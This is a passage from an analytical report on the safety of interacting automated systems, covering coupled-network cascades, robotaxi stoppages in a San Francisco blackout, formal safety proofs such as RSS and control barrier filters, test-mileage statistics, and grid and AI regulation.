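For large networks with random links, let $k$ be the average number of links per node, $p$ the share of power nodes that survive the first failure, and $P$ the share still working at the end. In a single network,

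$$P = p\left(1 - e^{-kP}\right).$$

The exponential is the probability that none of a node's links leads to the working cluster. In the coupled system, a node and its partner must both have such a link, each in its own network, so

$$P = p\left(1 - e^{-kP}\right)^2.$$

With four links per node, the equations give these results:

| Power nodes that fail first | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled networks |
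|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually. The coupled networks seem only slightly worse until the initial failure passes about 39%, and then they collapse completely. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that networks with a few highly connected hubs, which withstand random failures well on their own, become especially fragile when coupled, because a hub can then fail when a poorly connected node it depends on fails.

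The main objection is that the model misrepresents how a grid fails. In the model, a power node fails when it loses its connection to the largest cluster. In a real grid, a separated part can keep running if it has enough generation, and a connected line can fail because power from elsewhere has overloaded it. Spain's blackout spread through voltage, which the model does not include. It also omits operators, who can disconnect some customers to keep the power on for the rest, and the batteries that keep a telephone mast working for a few hours.

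Correcting these omissions can reverse the conclusion. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), Korkali, Veneman and colleagues included power flows in their model, along with the ability to use communications to control the grid during a cascade. In all but their most extreme case, closer coupling made the grid less vulnerable, because the benefit of the information to operators outweighed the harm from the dependence. The 2010 model is therefore a poor guide to how large a failure a real city can survive. It is more useful as a warning that two networks can fail together even if each passes its tests separately.

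The San Francisco failure only partly resembled the model. It came back to the substation, where, according to GSMinfo's summary, a fire crew lost several minutes freeing a stuck car. There is no evidence that this delay caused further power loss, which would have continued the loop.

### Links between services in a smart city

A city needs to know which services would stop together and which can continue alone. The table lists the links that failed in San Francisco alongside possible fallbacks.

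| Service | What it needs | What went wrong | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Power | Signals went dark in December | Batteries at the busiest junctions |
| Robotaxis | Answers from remote staff | Cars waited at junctions in December | A rule for clearing the junction without an answer |
| Charging | Power and open roads | Depots lost power in December; cars ran flat in July | A minimum charge before a car enters a crowded area |
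| Emergency services | Open roads and contact with fleet operators | Cars blocked crews, and callers waited on hold | A separate hotline and a quick way to move a car by hand |

A fallback helps only if it survives the original failure. The blackout also affected mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's new ability to tell its cars about an outage reduces the load on remote staff, but the message still has to reach the cars. Cars could also learn to infer an outage after meeting several dark signals in a row. If signals and telephone masts both have batteries that last four hours, a five-hour power cut disables both at once. Longer-lasting batteries in the masts would let drivers and emergency crews keep communicating after the signals fail.

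Recovery from a failure also creates links between infrastructures. If 800 robotaxis return to their depots during a power cut and all start charging at 50 kW when the supply comes back, they add 40 MW to a grid that operators are still restoring. A random delay like the one in British home chargers would make the increase more gradual. A depot could also wait for the system operator's permission before charging.

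Testing each service separately is unlikely to reveal such problems, just as no data centre in Virginia could have predicted the joint loss by testing its own equipment. A joint exercise could cut power, slow the mobile network and close several roads at the same time, then measure how long an ambulance takes to get through. San Francisco's transportation authority is working with its counterpart in neighbouring Contra Costa County on shared emergency plans and communication protocols, and this work could provide a setting for such an exercise.

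## Safety guarantees for systems of many agents

A joint exercise can test only a few combinations of failures, but a mathematical proof can cover every situation that fits its assumptions, however many vehicles or devices take part. The proof's value depends on whether those assumptions hold in real traffic and power grids, and whether it establishes the property people need.

### Four cars at a crossroads

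In the crossroads deadlock described earlier, four cars arrive together and each gives way to the car on its right. The car from the south waits for the car from the east, which waits for the car from the north. The car from the north waits for the car from the west, which waits for the car from the south. The safety property holds because no cars collide, but the progress property fails because no car ever crosses.

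If the car from the north is missing, the car from the east has nobody on its right and goes first. The car from the south follows, and the car from the west goes last. A deadlock requires a closed loop of cars waiting for each other, so tests with two or three cars would never reveal this deadlock.

A similar problem arises at the all-way stop in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2024), where the car that stopped first goes first. Two cars that stopped at the same time would block each other. Bozga and Sifakis exclude such ties from their proof and suggest breaking them with a fixed priority order among the entries. A waiting car then lets at most one car from each of the other three entries go before it, as long as the cars ahead leave promptly. As with the cars competing for two chargers, identical agents need some arbitrary difference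 before they can take different roles.

### Contracts between vehicles and a coordinator

An assume-guarantee contract requires a component to behave in a stated way as long as its surroundings meet stated conditions. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2022) uses such contracts to make traffic safe by construction. A central program gives each vehicle a free space, a stretch of road ahead that no other vehicle may enter. After each short cycle of movement, the vehicles report their new positions and the program allocates new spaces.

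Let $f$ be the length of a vehicle's free space, $v$ its speed and $B(v)$ the distance it needs to stop. The vehicle assumes that it can stop within its space at the start of the cycle, so $B(v) \le f$. It promises to travel a distance $\delta$ and finish at a speed $v'$ such that

$$\delta + B(v') \le f.$$

The coordinator assumes that every vehicle stayed within its space and that the unused parts of these spaces do not overlap. It guarantees that the new spaces do not overlap and that each is at least as long as the unused part of the vehicle's old space.

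For example, a car travels at 10 metres per second with 25 metres of free space, can brake at 5 m/s² and makes one decision per second. It needs 10 metres to stop. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² for one second, it covers 11 metres and then needs 14.4 to stop. The total of 25.4 metres exceeds the free space, so this acceleration is not allowed. Holding its speed takes 10 + 10 = 20 metres, which is allowed. Full braking takes 7.5 + 2.5 = 10 metres, exactly the stopping distance it started with. Full braking is therefore always allowed, so the car never runs out of safe actions.

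Safety follows by induction. If the spaces do not overlap at the start and every car can stop within its own, both conditions remain true after every cycle. The argument works for any number of vehicles, and the coordinator needs no information about how each manufacturer's software sets a car's speed.

The coordinator could keep this contract by never giving any vehicle more space, but then all the vehicles would soon stop. Bozga and Sifakis therefore add two requirements, which together ensure that some vehicle is always moving. A vehicle with at least a set minimum of space must move, and if every vehicle has stopped, the coordinator must give at least one of them that minimum.

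Ordinary traffic rules are not enough to keep the second promise. Cars can fill a roundabout so that nobody inside can leave and nobody outside can enter, without anyone breaking a rule. Bozga and Sifakis show that the coordinator can prevent this by limiting the number of cars on every loop of road. If one car can block a junction and each stopped car takes up a length $\ell$ of street, the number needed to block a loop with $J$ junctions and streets of length $L_e$ is

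$$J + \sum_e \lfloor L_e/\ell \rfloor.$$

The brackets mean rounding down, so a 50-metre street holds 6 cars if each needs 8 metres. A city block with four junctions and four such streets can lock up with 4 + 4 × 6 = 28 cars. With 27, at least one car has room to move. Keeping to 27 means holding some drivers outside the loop while the road in front of them looks free.

The progress theorem is also weaker than most drivers would want, because it guarantees only that some vehicle is moving. A car on a minor road that gives way to an endless stream of traffic may wait forever without contradicting the theorem.

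### Driving without a coordinator

Real roads have no central program, so in their later paper Bozga and Sifakis let each vehicle work out its own free space from what it can see and from the traffic rules. Where its view ends, it has to assume that another vehicle is coming at the speed limit from just out of sight. Before entering a main road with speed limit $V$, it needs a clear distance

$$d \ge VT + B(V),$$

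where $T$ is the time it takes to get through. With a limit of 15 metres per second, a manoeuvre of 4 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², it needs 60 + 22.5 = 82.5 metres. If a hedge cuts the view to 60 metres, the condition never holds and the car waits forever beside an empty road. A human driver would edge forward to see more, or take a chance.

The main theorem is that vehicles that start in a safe state and follow these policies never collide and always obey the traffic rules. It assumes that a separate perception system supplies a correct picture of the surroundings and that every vehicle obeys the rules. It also requires that a vehicle's view never shrinks as it advances and that junctions are far enough apart to handle one at a time. Fog, a passing lorry or two junctions close together would violate the more technical of these assumptions, which Bozga and Sifakis call mild. Their model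 contains only vehicles and signals, so it does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road.

Contracts written by different manufacturers must also be compatible. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) points out that if one vehicle's promised behaviour falls outside another's assumptions, the two are not guaranteed to behave correctly together. An ambulance that crosses on red may be following its own rules, but it violates the assumptions of every car with a green light. The paper suggests that a public body could impose a common set of basic rules on all self-driving cars.

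### The minimum following distance

The most detailed set of such rules for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically, and the first is not to hit anyone from behind. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), Hasuo explains that the aim is to break safety down into conditions engineers can check, more than to specify how to drive.

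The follower plans for a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes at up to $a_{\text{lead}}$. During its response time $\rho$, the follower may still be accelerating at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$, and after that it brakes at no less than $a_{\text{brake}}$. If the follower's speed is $v_r$ and the leader's is $v_f$, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{lead}}},$$

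or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second. The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at 3 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower covers 10 + 0.375 metres while responding and reaches 21.5 metres per second. It then needs another 57.8 metres to stop, while the leader stops in 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres, which takes just over two seconds to cover at 20 metres per second.

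Most of that distance comes from assuming that the follower brakes half as hard as the leader. If the follower also braked at 8 m/s², 14 metres would be enough. If the follower had to assume that the leader could stop instantly, it would need 68 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally then. They want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what drivers may expect of each other.

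When the gap becomes too short, the car behind has its response time and must then brake until the gap is safe again. The proof that it never hits the car in front goes from one safe moment to the next. The proof is simple because only the car behind must keep the gap safe. If the car in front also had to speed up for someone approaching fast from behind, a car in the middle might have to brake and accelerate at the same time. Under the current rules, a car can check each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the following-distance rules, using a computer to check each step of the proof, for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars meeting head-on.

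If every road user follows all the rules, there are no collisions. If someone breaks them, the automated car can still be in a crash, but under the rules, whoever broke them is responsible. No set of rules for a single car can prevent every crash, because a car boxed in by three others on a motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it.

### What the proof assumes about perception and other drivers

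If the leader in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25. A follower that kept exactly the minimum gap and did only what RSS requires would hit it at about 6 metres per second. If rain reduces the follower's braking to 3 m/s² while a leader with better tyres can still manage 8, the minimum gap grows from 43 metres to 62. *VLM-CASE* (2026) criticises RSS and similar methods for relying on values for response time and braking ability that engineers set when they design the car, without information about current conditions.

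The formula also depends on detecting the car in front. If the perception system misses that car, RSS cannot guarantee even its first rule, as *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out. If the system instead detects a "ghost" object that isn't there, the car can brake hard unnecessarily with another vehicle close behind.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using three perception systems based on different technologies and following the majority. If each system misses a danger once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, at least two fail together about 3 times in 10 billion hours. Engineers could then test each system over a realistic number of hours and still claim a very low combined failure rate.

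That multiplication underestimates the risk if the systems share a weakness. If just 1% of each system's failures come from a cause that defeats all three, such as heavy snow, they fail together once in 10 million hours, over 300 times as often as if their failures were independent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence in their mathematics, but a short test cannot show how large it is.

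Cars could also pool what they perceive. In *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025) studied vehicles around an intersection that disagree about whether a pedestrian is present. They found that following the majority does not necessarily make the answer more reliable. Suppose a nearby car is right 95% of the time and two distant ones are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right only 82% of the time. Saidi and colleagues propose ranking vehicles by attributes such as distance and viewing angle, and giving more weight to those that are better placed.

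### Filters that block unsafe actions

A runtime filter checks actions just before the agent carries them out, and changes any that are unsafe. The agent can then use a learned controller that nobody knows how to verify, because the guarantee comes from the filter. The overrides on Interstate 24's speed signs are a simple example of such a filter.

Many filters use a control barrier function, a number $h(x)$ that is positive when the state $x$ is safe and zero at the edge of danger. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the approach with cars in mind. Let $u$ be the action, $f(x)$ how the state changes without it and $g(x)$ how the action alters that change. The condition, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states in this form, is

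$$\nabla h(x)^\top\bigl(f(x) + g(x)\,u\bigr) \ge -\alpha\,h(x).$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly when the system is far from danger but not at all at the edge of the safe region, so a system that starts safe stays safe. The filter selects the action closest to the one the controller proposed from among those that meet the condition.

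Take a car $x$ metres from a stop line, and suppose for simplicity that its controller sets the speed $u$ directly. With $h = x$, the distance shrinks at the rate $u$, so the condition becomes $-u \ge -\alpha x$, or

$$u \le \alpha x.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second and the controller commands 12 metres per second, the filter does nothing until the car is 24 metres from the line. It then limits the speed to 6 metres per second at 12 metres and 3 metres per second at 6 metres, so the car keeps getting closer to the line but never crosses it.

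A real car cannot change speed instantly. To follow this limit, it has to brake at $\alpha u$, which is 6 m/s² when the filter first acts. If the brakes can manage only 4 m/s², the car cannot stay within the limit. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study this problem, in which no action satisfies both the safety condition and the limits of the equipment. For a class of simple systems, they derive tests that find where it can happen. In the example, lowering $\alpha$ to 1/3 avoids the problem, because the car then starts to slow at 36 metres and never has to brake harder than 4 m/s².

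### When several filters meet

Two robots approach each other head-on, each trying to reach a goal behind the other. Their filters keep them at least a metre apart, so they slow down and stop at that distance. Moving forward would break the safety condition and moving sideways would bring neither closer to its goal, so the allowed action closest to each controller's command is to stand still. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) describes this deadlock and warns that a small nudge may free the robots but doesn't guarantee that they stay free.

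*The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) explains deadlock as a balance of forces, in which each robot's attraction to its goal cancels the push from the safety condition. This happens at the edge of the safe region, where the safety filter is active. Even a single agent can get stuck this way, for instance when an obstacle stands directly between it and its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points, as well as filtered systems that circle endlessly.

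Giving agents different controller settings does not reliably prevent deadlock, because a symmetrical layout can still force them into it (*Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, 2026). The methods that work give the agents different roles or temporarily change their goals. In *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023), one robot speeds up and the other slows down. *FORMULA* (2026) describes four robots that had to keep a formation and stalled in front of an intersection. They crossed safely once their software could detect the stall and briefly bend the formation.

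Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, instead build preferences about which robot yields into the filters. They derive conditions that rule out deadlock and test the method in simulation. Because robots have limited braking power, the method needs a larger safety margin, and no choice of settings fully removes that need. It also requires all robots to use compatible yielding preferences, which competing manufacturers would have to agree on.

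Filters can fail to prevent a collision if they divide the work wrongly. Suppose two cars have to reduce their closing speed by 6 metres per second, and each car's software leaves 60% of the reduction to the other. Each contributes 2.4, and together they fall 1.2 short. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) avoids this by having both cars calculate the same limits from the same broadcast data, with fixed shares that add up to the full reduction. Neither filter then needs the other car's planned action as an input. However, the filters also reject some safe combinations of actions. If each car's share is 3, a plan in which one contributes 5 and the other 1 is safe, but the second car's filter will not allow it.

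### Stability conditions for grid devices

A condition that each grid device meets on its own can also guarantee a property of the whole grid, much as a line of cars has string stability if no car amplifies a disturbance. The best-known condition is passivity. A passive device never adds more energy to a disturbance than it has absorbed from it, so the device cannot keep an oscillation going.

Let $\omega_i$ be how far the frequency at device $i$ is from normal, and $p_i$ the extra power flowing into the device from the grid. The device is passive if it has a stored energy $S_i$, never negative, such that

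$$\frac{dS_i}{dt} \le p_i\,\omega_i.$$

A turbine with inertia $M$ and damping $D$ follows $M\,d\omega/dt = p - D\omega$. Its stored energy, $\tfrac12 M\omega^2$, changes at the rate $p\omega - D\omega^2$. This rate never exceeds $p\omega$, so the turbine is passive. A battery that draws extra power $p = K\omega$ when the frequency is high is also passive, because $p\omega = K\omega^2$ is never negative.

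If the lines between the devices lose no energy, any disturbance energy that leaves one device goes into a line or another device. The total energy stored in the devices and lines therefore cannot rise. This holds for any number of devices and any grid layout, so a new battery that passes the test can join without a new study of the whole system.

Some common equipment fails a similar test for voltage and current. The power supplies in a data centre draw nearly constant power, so when the voltage falls by 10% they draw about 11% more current, which pulls the voltage down further. Other devices may absorb the energy, however, so a rule that admitted only passive devices would exclude some harmless ones.

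Delay can turn a passive device into one that feeds an oscillation. Suppose a battery responds to the frequency as it was $\tau$ seconds ago, while the frequency swings $F$ times a second. On average, the battery removes energy from the oscillation in proportion to $\cos(2\pi F\tau)$, which becomes negative when the delay exceeds a quarter of a cycle. The first oscillation before the Spanish blackout swung 0.63 times a second, so a quarter of a cycle was 0.4 seconds, and a battery with a half-second delay would have made the oscillation worse.

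The passivity condition also leaves out how much power a device can supply. A saturated battery, meaning one already at full output, is still passive but cannot add more power. If a grid loses 3 GW and its batteries can add only 2 GW, the frequency keeps falling until something else closes the gap. Protection settings cause a bigger problem, because the calculation assumes that devices stay connected. In Spain, the danger came from plants that disconnected one after another, and a plant can pass every test of its normal behaviour right up to the voltage at which it disconnects. A useful guarantee would have to combine passivity with ride-through requirements and enough reserve.

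### How much driving would be enough

Operating experience tests everything at once, including the assumptions that proofs leave out. Its weakness is the time it takes to rule out rare failures. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. That chance falls to 5% when $\lambda n = \ln 20$, which is almost exactly 3. After $n$ hours without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about

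$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Failure rate to rule out (per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | Miles at 15 mph | Miles at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 45 million | 90 million |
| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 450 million | 900 million |
| $10^{-8}$ | 300 million | 4.5 billion | 9 billion |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 45 billion | 90 billion |

Sifakis considers failure rates of around $10^{-8}$ per hour necessary for safety-critical tasks, and calls them currently impossible to achieve with AI components. Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. At an average of 15 miles per hour, a plausible speed for city traffic, that is 18 million hours, or 6% of the 300 million failure-free hours needed to demonstrate such a rate. At 30 miles per hour, it is 9 million hours, or 3%. Assuming the lower speed, a kind of failure that never occurred in all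 that driving could still have a rate of $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, 17 times Sifakis's figure.

The hours also have to come from the same version of the system. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the count has to restart after any change to the planning software, because the change may have introduced a new fault. This is strict, because most of what engineers learned about the old version probably still applies, but the 3/n formula does not take it into account.

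Simulation can supply billions of miles of test driving, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that proving a simulator accurate is as hard as proving the car safe. Even if a simulator perfectly predicts the crash rate of one version of the software, it may be wrong about the next. The new version might make an odd move once in 100 million hours that confuses human drivers but not the simulated ones.

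Miles are also a poor measure of events that affect a whole fleet. When the power failed in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo's cars met dark traffic signals, but this was only one test of how the fleet copes with a large blackout. A fleet can drive 270 million miles and go through only a few such events.

### Waymo's record and Sifakis's doubts

The record is much more informative for common events. Waymo's analysis of those 270 million miles, which Fortune reported in November 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. If human drivers would have had 3 injury crashes per million miles, or 810 overall, the cars would have had about 146, and chance would typically change that number by only about 12. The larger uncertainty is whether the human drivers in the comparison faced the same roads and conditions. Waymo made the comparison itself, but a matching error would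 have to be very large to turn an 82% reduction into an increase.

The injury data and Sifakis's figure are compatible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal crashes for human drivers at about $10^{-6}$ per hour. If the 82% reduction also applied to fatal crashes, which injury data cannot establish, the rate would be 1.8 × $10^{-7}$. A reduction that large would save most of the lives now lost, but the rate would still be 18 times Sifakis's figure. His standard is sensible for a component that could bring down a whole network, but for a car that replaces a human driver, the comparison with human drivers matters more. On that evidence, Waymo's cars are already a large improvement. Their record is also hard to reconcile with his claim that today's AI agents fail when faced with the unpredictability of the physical world.

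His doubts about testing are more justified for systems of agents. Injury rates measure how well individual cars drive among other road users, but they provide little evidence about deadlocks, overloaded support centres or conflicts between fleets from different companies. These problems may be rare until there are many more automated cars.

Writing proofs takes much less human work than it did when Bozga and Sifakis wrote their papers. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem in which the AI model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. One such property is that certain programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The same methods could plausibly be used to verify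 the code of a runtime filter, a charger's response to commands or the rules for sharing a junction.

A machine-written proof still covers only the property someone asked for. A proof checker would accept a correct proof that the four cars at the crossroads never collide, even if the cars were deadlocked. An engineer would find the deadlock only by also asking for a proof that the cars eventually cross. Perception is even harder to verify, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian to check a camera's output against.

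Proof can, however, make operating evidence more informative. If the RSS proof is right and the software implements it correctly, a car can hit the one in front only when an assumption fails, for instance if the car in front brakes harder than 8 m/s² or the sensors miss that car. Such failures are far more common than crashes because most end harmlessly. If cars in front brake that hard once in 10,000 hours, 18 million hours of driving contain about 1,800 examples, enough to measure the rate and see whether it changes with the weather, the city or a new version of the software. Bozga and Sifakis similarly suggest using their coordinator to monitor whether each vehicle satisfies its contract.

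## Responsibility for the system as a whole

A certificate, like most proofs and safety records, covers one product. A laboratory tests a charger or an inverter against a standard, and the manufacturer is responsible for the result. But the manufacturer does not decide how many similar devices share a cable or which settings their owners choose, so it cannot take responsibility for their combined effect.

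Suppose a grid can withstand the sudden loss of 600 MW of demand, and ten data centres of 100 MW each switch to backup power during the same voltage dip. Each would pass a test on its own, because the grid can safely lose 100 MW, but together they remove 1,000 MW. Each owner can truthfully say that the grid would still have lost 900 MW if its own site had stayed connected, so an investigation that considered the owners one at a time would clear all ten. The safe limit applies to the total loss, so someone has to be responsible for the total.

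### Who runs a grid and who runs a city's streets

On a power grid, that is the job of the system operator, such as NESO or PJM. City traffic has no equivalent. San Francisco divides the work like this:

| Part of the system | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| Permission to run cars without a driver | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |
| Permission for those cars to carry paying passengers | California Public Utilities Commission |
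| Vehicle defects and recalls | The federal road safety regulator |
| Traffic signals | The city's transport agency |
| Power for the signals | PG&E |
| Route advice | Each navigation company |
| Reaching fires and patients | Fire, ambulance and police services |

Nobody on this list can direct all the others. When robotaxis blocked the streets in December 2025, the mayor had to text Waymo's chief executive. The arrangement works on most days because human drivers improvise and rarely all make the same mistake at once. A single operator is also less necessary for traffic than for a power grid, because a jam in one district does not stop the whole city within seconds.

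Even a grid operator has limited authority. PJM wanted large new customers, such as data centres, to arrange their own power supply or lose power first in an emergency. According to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, FERC, the federal energy regulator, decided in October 2026 that PJM had gone too far, and left it to the states to choose who loses power first. PJM did get a registry of large customers. PJM must therefore keep the grid in balance while other authorities decide whom it may disconnect to do so.

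### NERC's alert on data centres

NERC issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* on 4 May 2026. It is a Level 3 alert, the most serious kind, and lists seven "essential actions".

| Action | Who should carry it out |
|---|---|
| 1. List the technical data needed from data centres, including backup-power settings, and collect it | Grid planners, with transmission owners adding it to their connection requirements |
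| 2. Study how much more computing demand each area can take, and which faults could make many sites leave together | Grid planners |
| 3. Treat growth, new settings or a new use of a site as a reason to repeat the studies | Planning coordinators |
| 4. Test sites when they connect, if possible with the voltage 10% too high and 10% too low | Transmission owners |
| 5. Prevent routine faults from cutting off data centres, and work with their owners to improve ride-through | Grid planners and transmission owners |
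| 6. Install recorders to capture how sites behave during disturbances | Transmission owners |
| 7. Set up direct communication with data centres and give them instructions to prevent emergencies | Grid operators |

The actions are not compulsory, despite their name. The organisations that received the alert had to acknowledge it by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August, but they face no penalty for not taking the actions.

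Data-centre owners did not have to do even that, because NERC's rules bind only registered organisations, and data centres were not registered. According to National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026), the standards covered those who plan and run the grid and generally treated demand as a quantity to plan for. The alert therefore tells utilities to collect settings from customers whom NERC does not require to provide them. A utility can make the data a condition of connecting a new site, but it probably has less leverage over an existing one.

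The firmest wording in the fifth action applies to data centres that the grid cuts off. It explicitly excludes reductions that customers start themselves, such as the record loss in Virginia in July 2026. For those reductions, transmission owners should work with customers "where possible" to improve ride-through, up to the limits of the equipment.

### Putting data centres on the register

NERC's remedy is to create two new types of registered organisation, the Computational Load Owner and the Computational Load Operator. The law allows this because FERC's authority over reliability covers all users of the main grid as well as its owners and operators.

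In April 2026 NERC proposed to register sites that draw at least 20 MW at 60 kV or more. After comments, it raised the thresholds in August to 50 MW and 100 kV. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026) estimates that American data centres will draw about 79,500 MW by the end of 2027, and that sites above the new threshold will account for 86% of that. A threshold of 75 MW, which Texas uses for its own rules, would cover 80%.

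The remaining 14% comes to about 11,300 MW, roughly three times the loss in July. These sites are smaller and more spread out, so they are unlikely to all react at once to a single fault. But Germany's solar inverters were far smaller, and they were dangerous because they shared a setting. A threshold based on site size does not account for the risk from shared settings, so planners will still need to know which backup equipment the smaller sites use.

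Three standards would apply to registered sites. The first covers connection studies and computer models, the second covers data and communication during operation, and the third covers the coordination of protective equipment and the recording of disturbances. NERC plans to draft a separate standard in 2027 for staying connected during a disturbance. The first three would give grid operators much better information about data centres before any rule requires the centres to stay connected during a fault.

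In July, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) made NERC's voluntary timetable mandatory. NERC had to file the first standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for the next set by 1 March 2027. FERC also expected the registration rules by the end of December. The standards had passed NERC's final ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). None of the new duties was in force in early December 2026, and Brinckman expects approval in the first quarter of 2027.

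PJM is seeking its own ride-through rule before there is a national standard. In a separate filing in November, it asked FERC to let it require data centres to stay connected during faults, according to Infobae's *El mayor operador eléctrico de Estados Unidos propuso reducir a un año* (2026). If FERC agrees, the region with the largest recorded loss will have a binding rule before most of the country.

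### California's rules for robotaxis

California's main changes took effect in 2026, but most were in preparation before the December blackout. Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law, has applied since 1 July 2026. It requires a dedicated telephone line for emergency services and a voice link in each car to a remote human operator. Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic message marking an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. Police can send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

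DMV regulations adopted in April 2026 require companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. They also set requirements for remote staff and let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, area or operating conditions without suspending its permit.

These rules work well when one car blocks one fire engine, but a citywide stoppage is harder to handle. A company can direct its fleet to leave an area within two minutes, but a car waiting at a dark traffic light for a remote answer may not be able to obey. For the instruction to work, officials would have to send their message before the cars got stuck, and the mobile network would have to be working. Training remote staff also does not ensure that enough are on duty. A rule aimed at the queue for remote help would set a maximum wait for cars as well as callers.

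Limits on operation, such as California's freeway ban, are the most direct tool because they reduce how many cars can fail together. San Francisco cannot impose such a limit itself, since state agencies issue the permits. The city can question companies at hearings, as it did in March, and agree emergency plans with its neighbours, but the people affected by a stoppage have to persuade others to prevent the next one.

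### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to AI systems it classes as high-risk. In infrastructure, these are systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and monitor the systems once they are in use.

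A learned controller for traffic signals would probably qualify as high-risk if its failure could endanger people. A program that charges a car in the cheapest hour probably would not, because its purpose is to save money, even though ten thousand copies working as intended can overload a transformer. Cars come under separate EU vehicle-approval laws, so the high-risk duties do not apply to them directly, but the European Commission has to take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

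The duties are not yet in force. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure uses listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

The Act covers interactions between AI systems, but only through duties on each provider separately. A provider must consider misuse that could foreseeably result from its system's interaction with other AI systems, and make its own system as resilient as possible to faults arising from such interaction. Monitoring after sale must include an analysis of interactions with other AI systems "where relevant". But two providers can each complete this analysis without access to the other's settings, and no authority has to approve the combination. If two compliant traffic controllers on neighbouring streets send cars back and forth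 between them, nobody has a file on how the two work together.

The Act also covers only AI. Many of the devices behind the blackouts fall outside its definition of an AI system because they follow fixed rules that engineers wrote, such as disconnecting above a certain voltage or after three dips in a minute. Full compliance with the Act would probably not have prevented the Spanish blackout or the data-centre losses in Virginia, so protection against a repeat has to come from grid rules.

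### Failures that no single organisation can fix

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find such gaps. Its framework, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, sorts systems by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and none of them can change the whole system alone. An open environment has no central authority. The further a system is from singular governance, the more its safety depends on measures that the organisation deploying an agent cannot take by itself.

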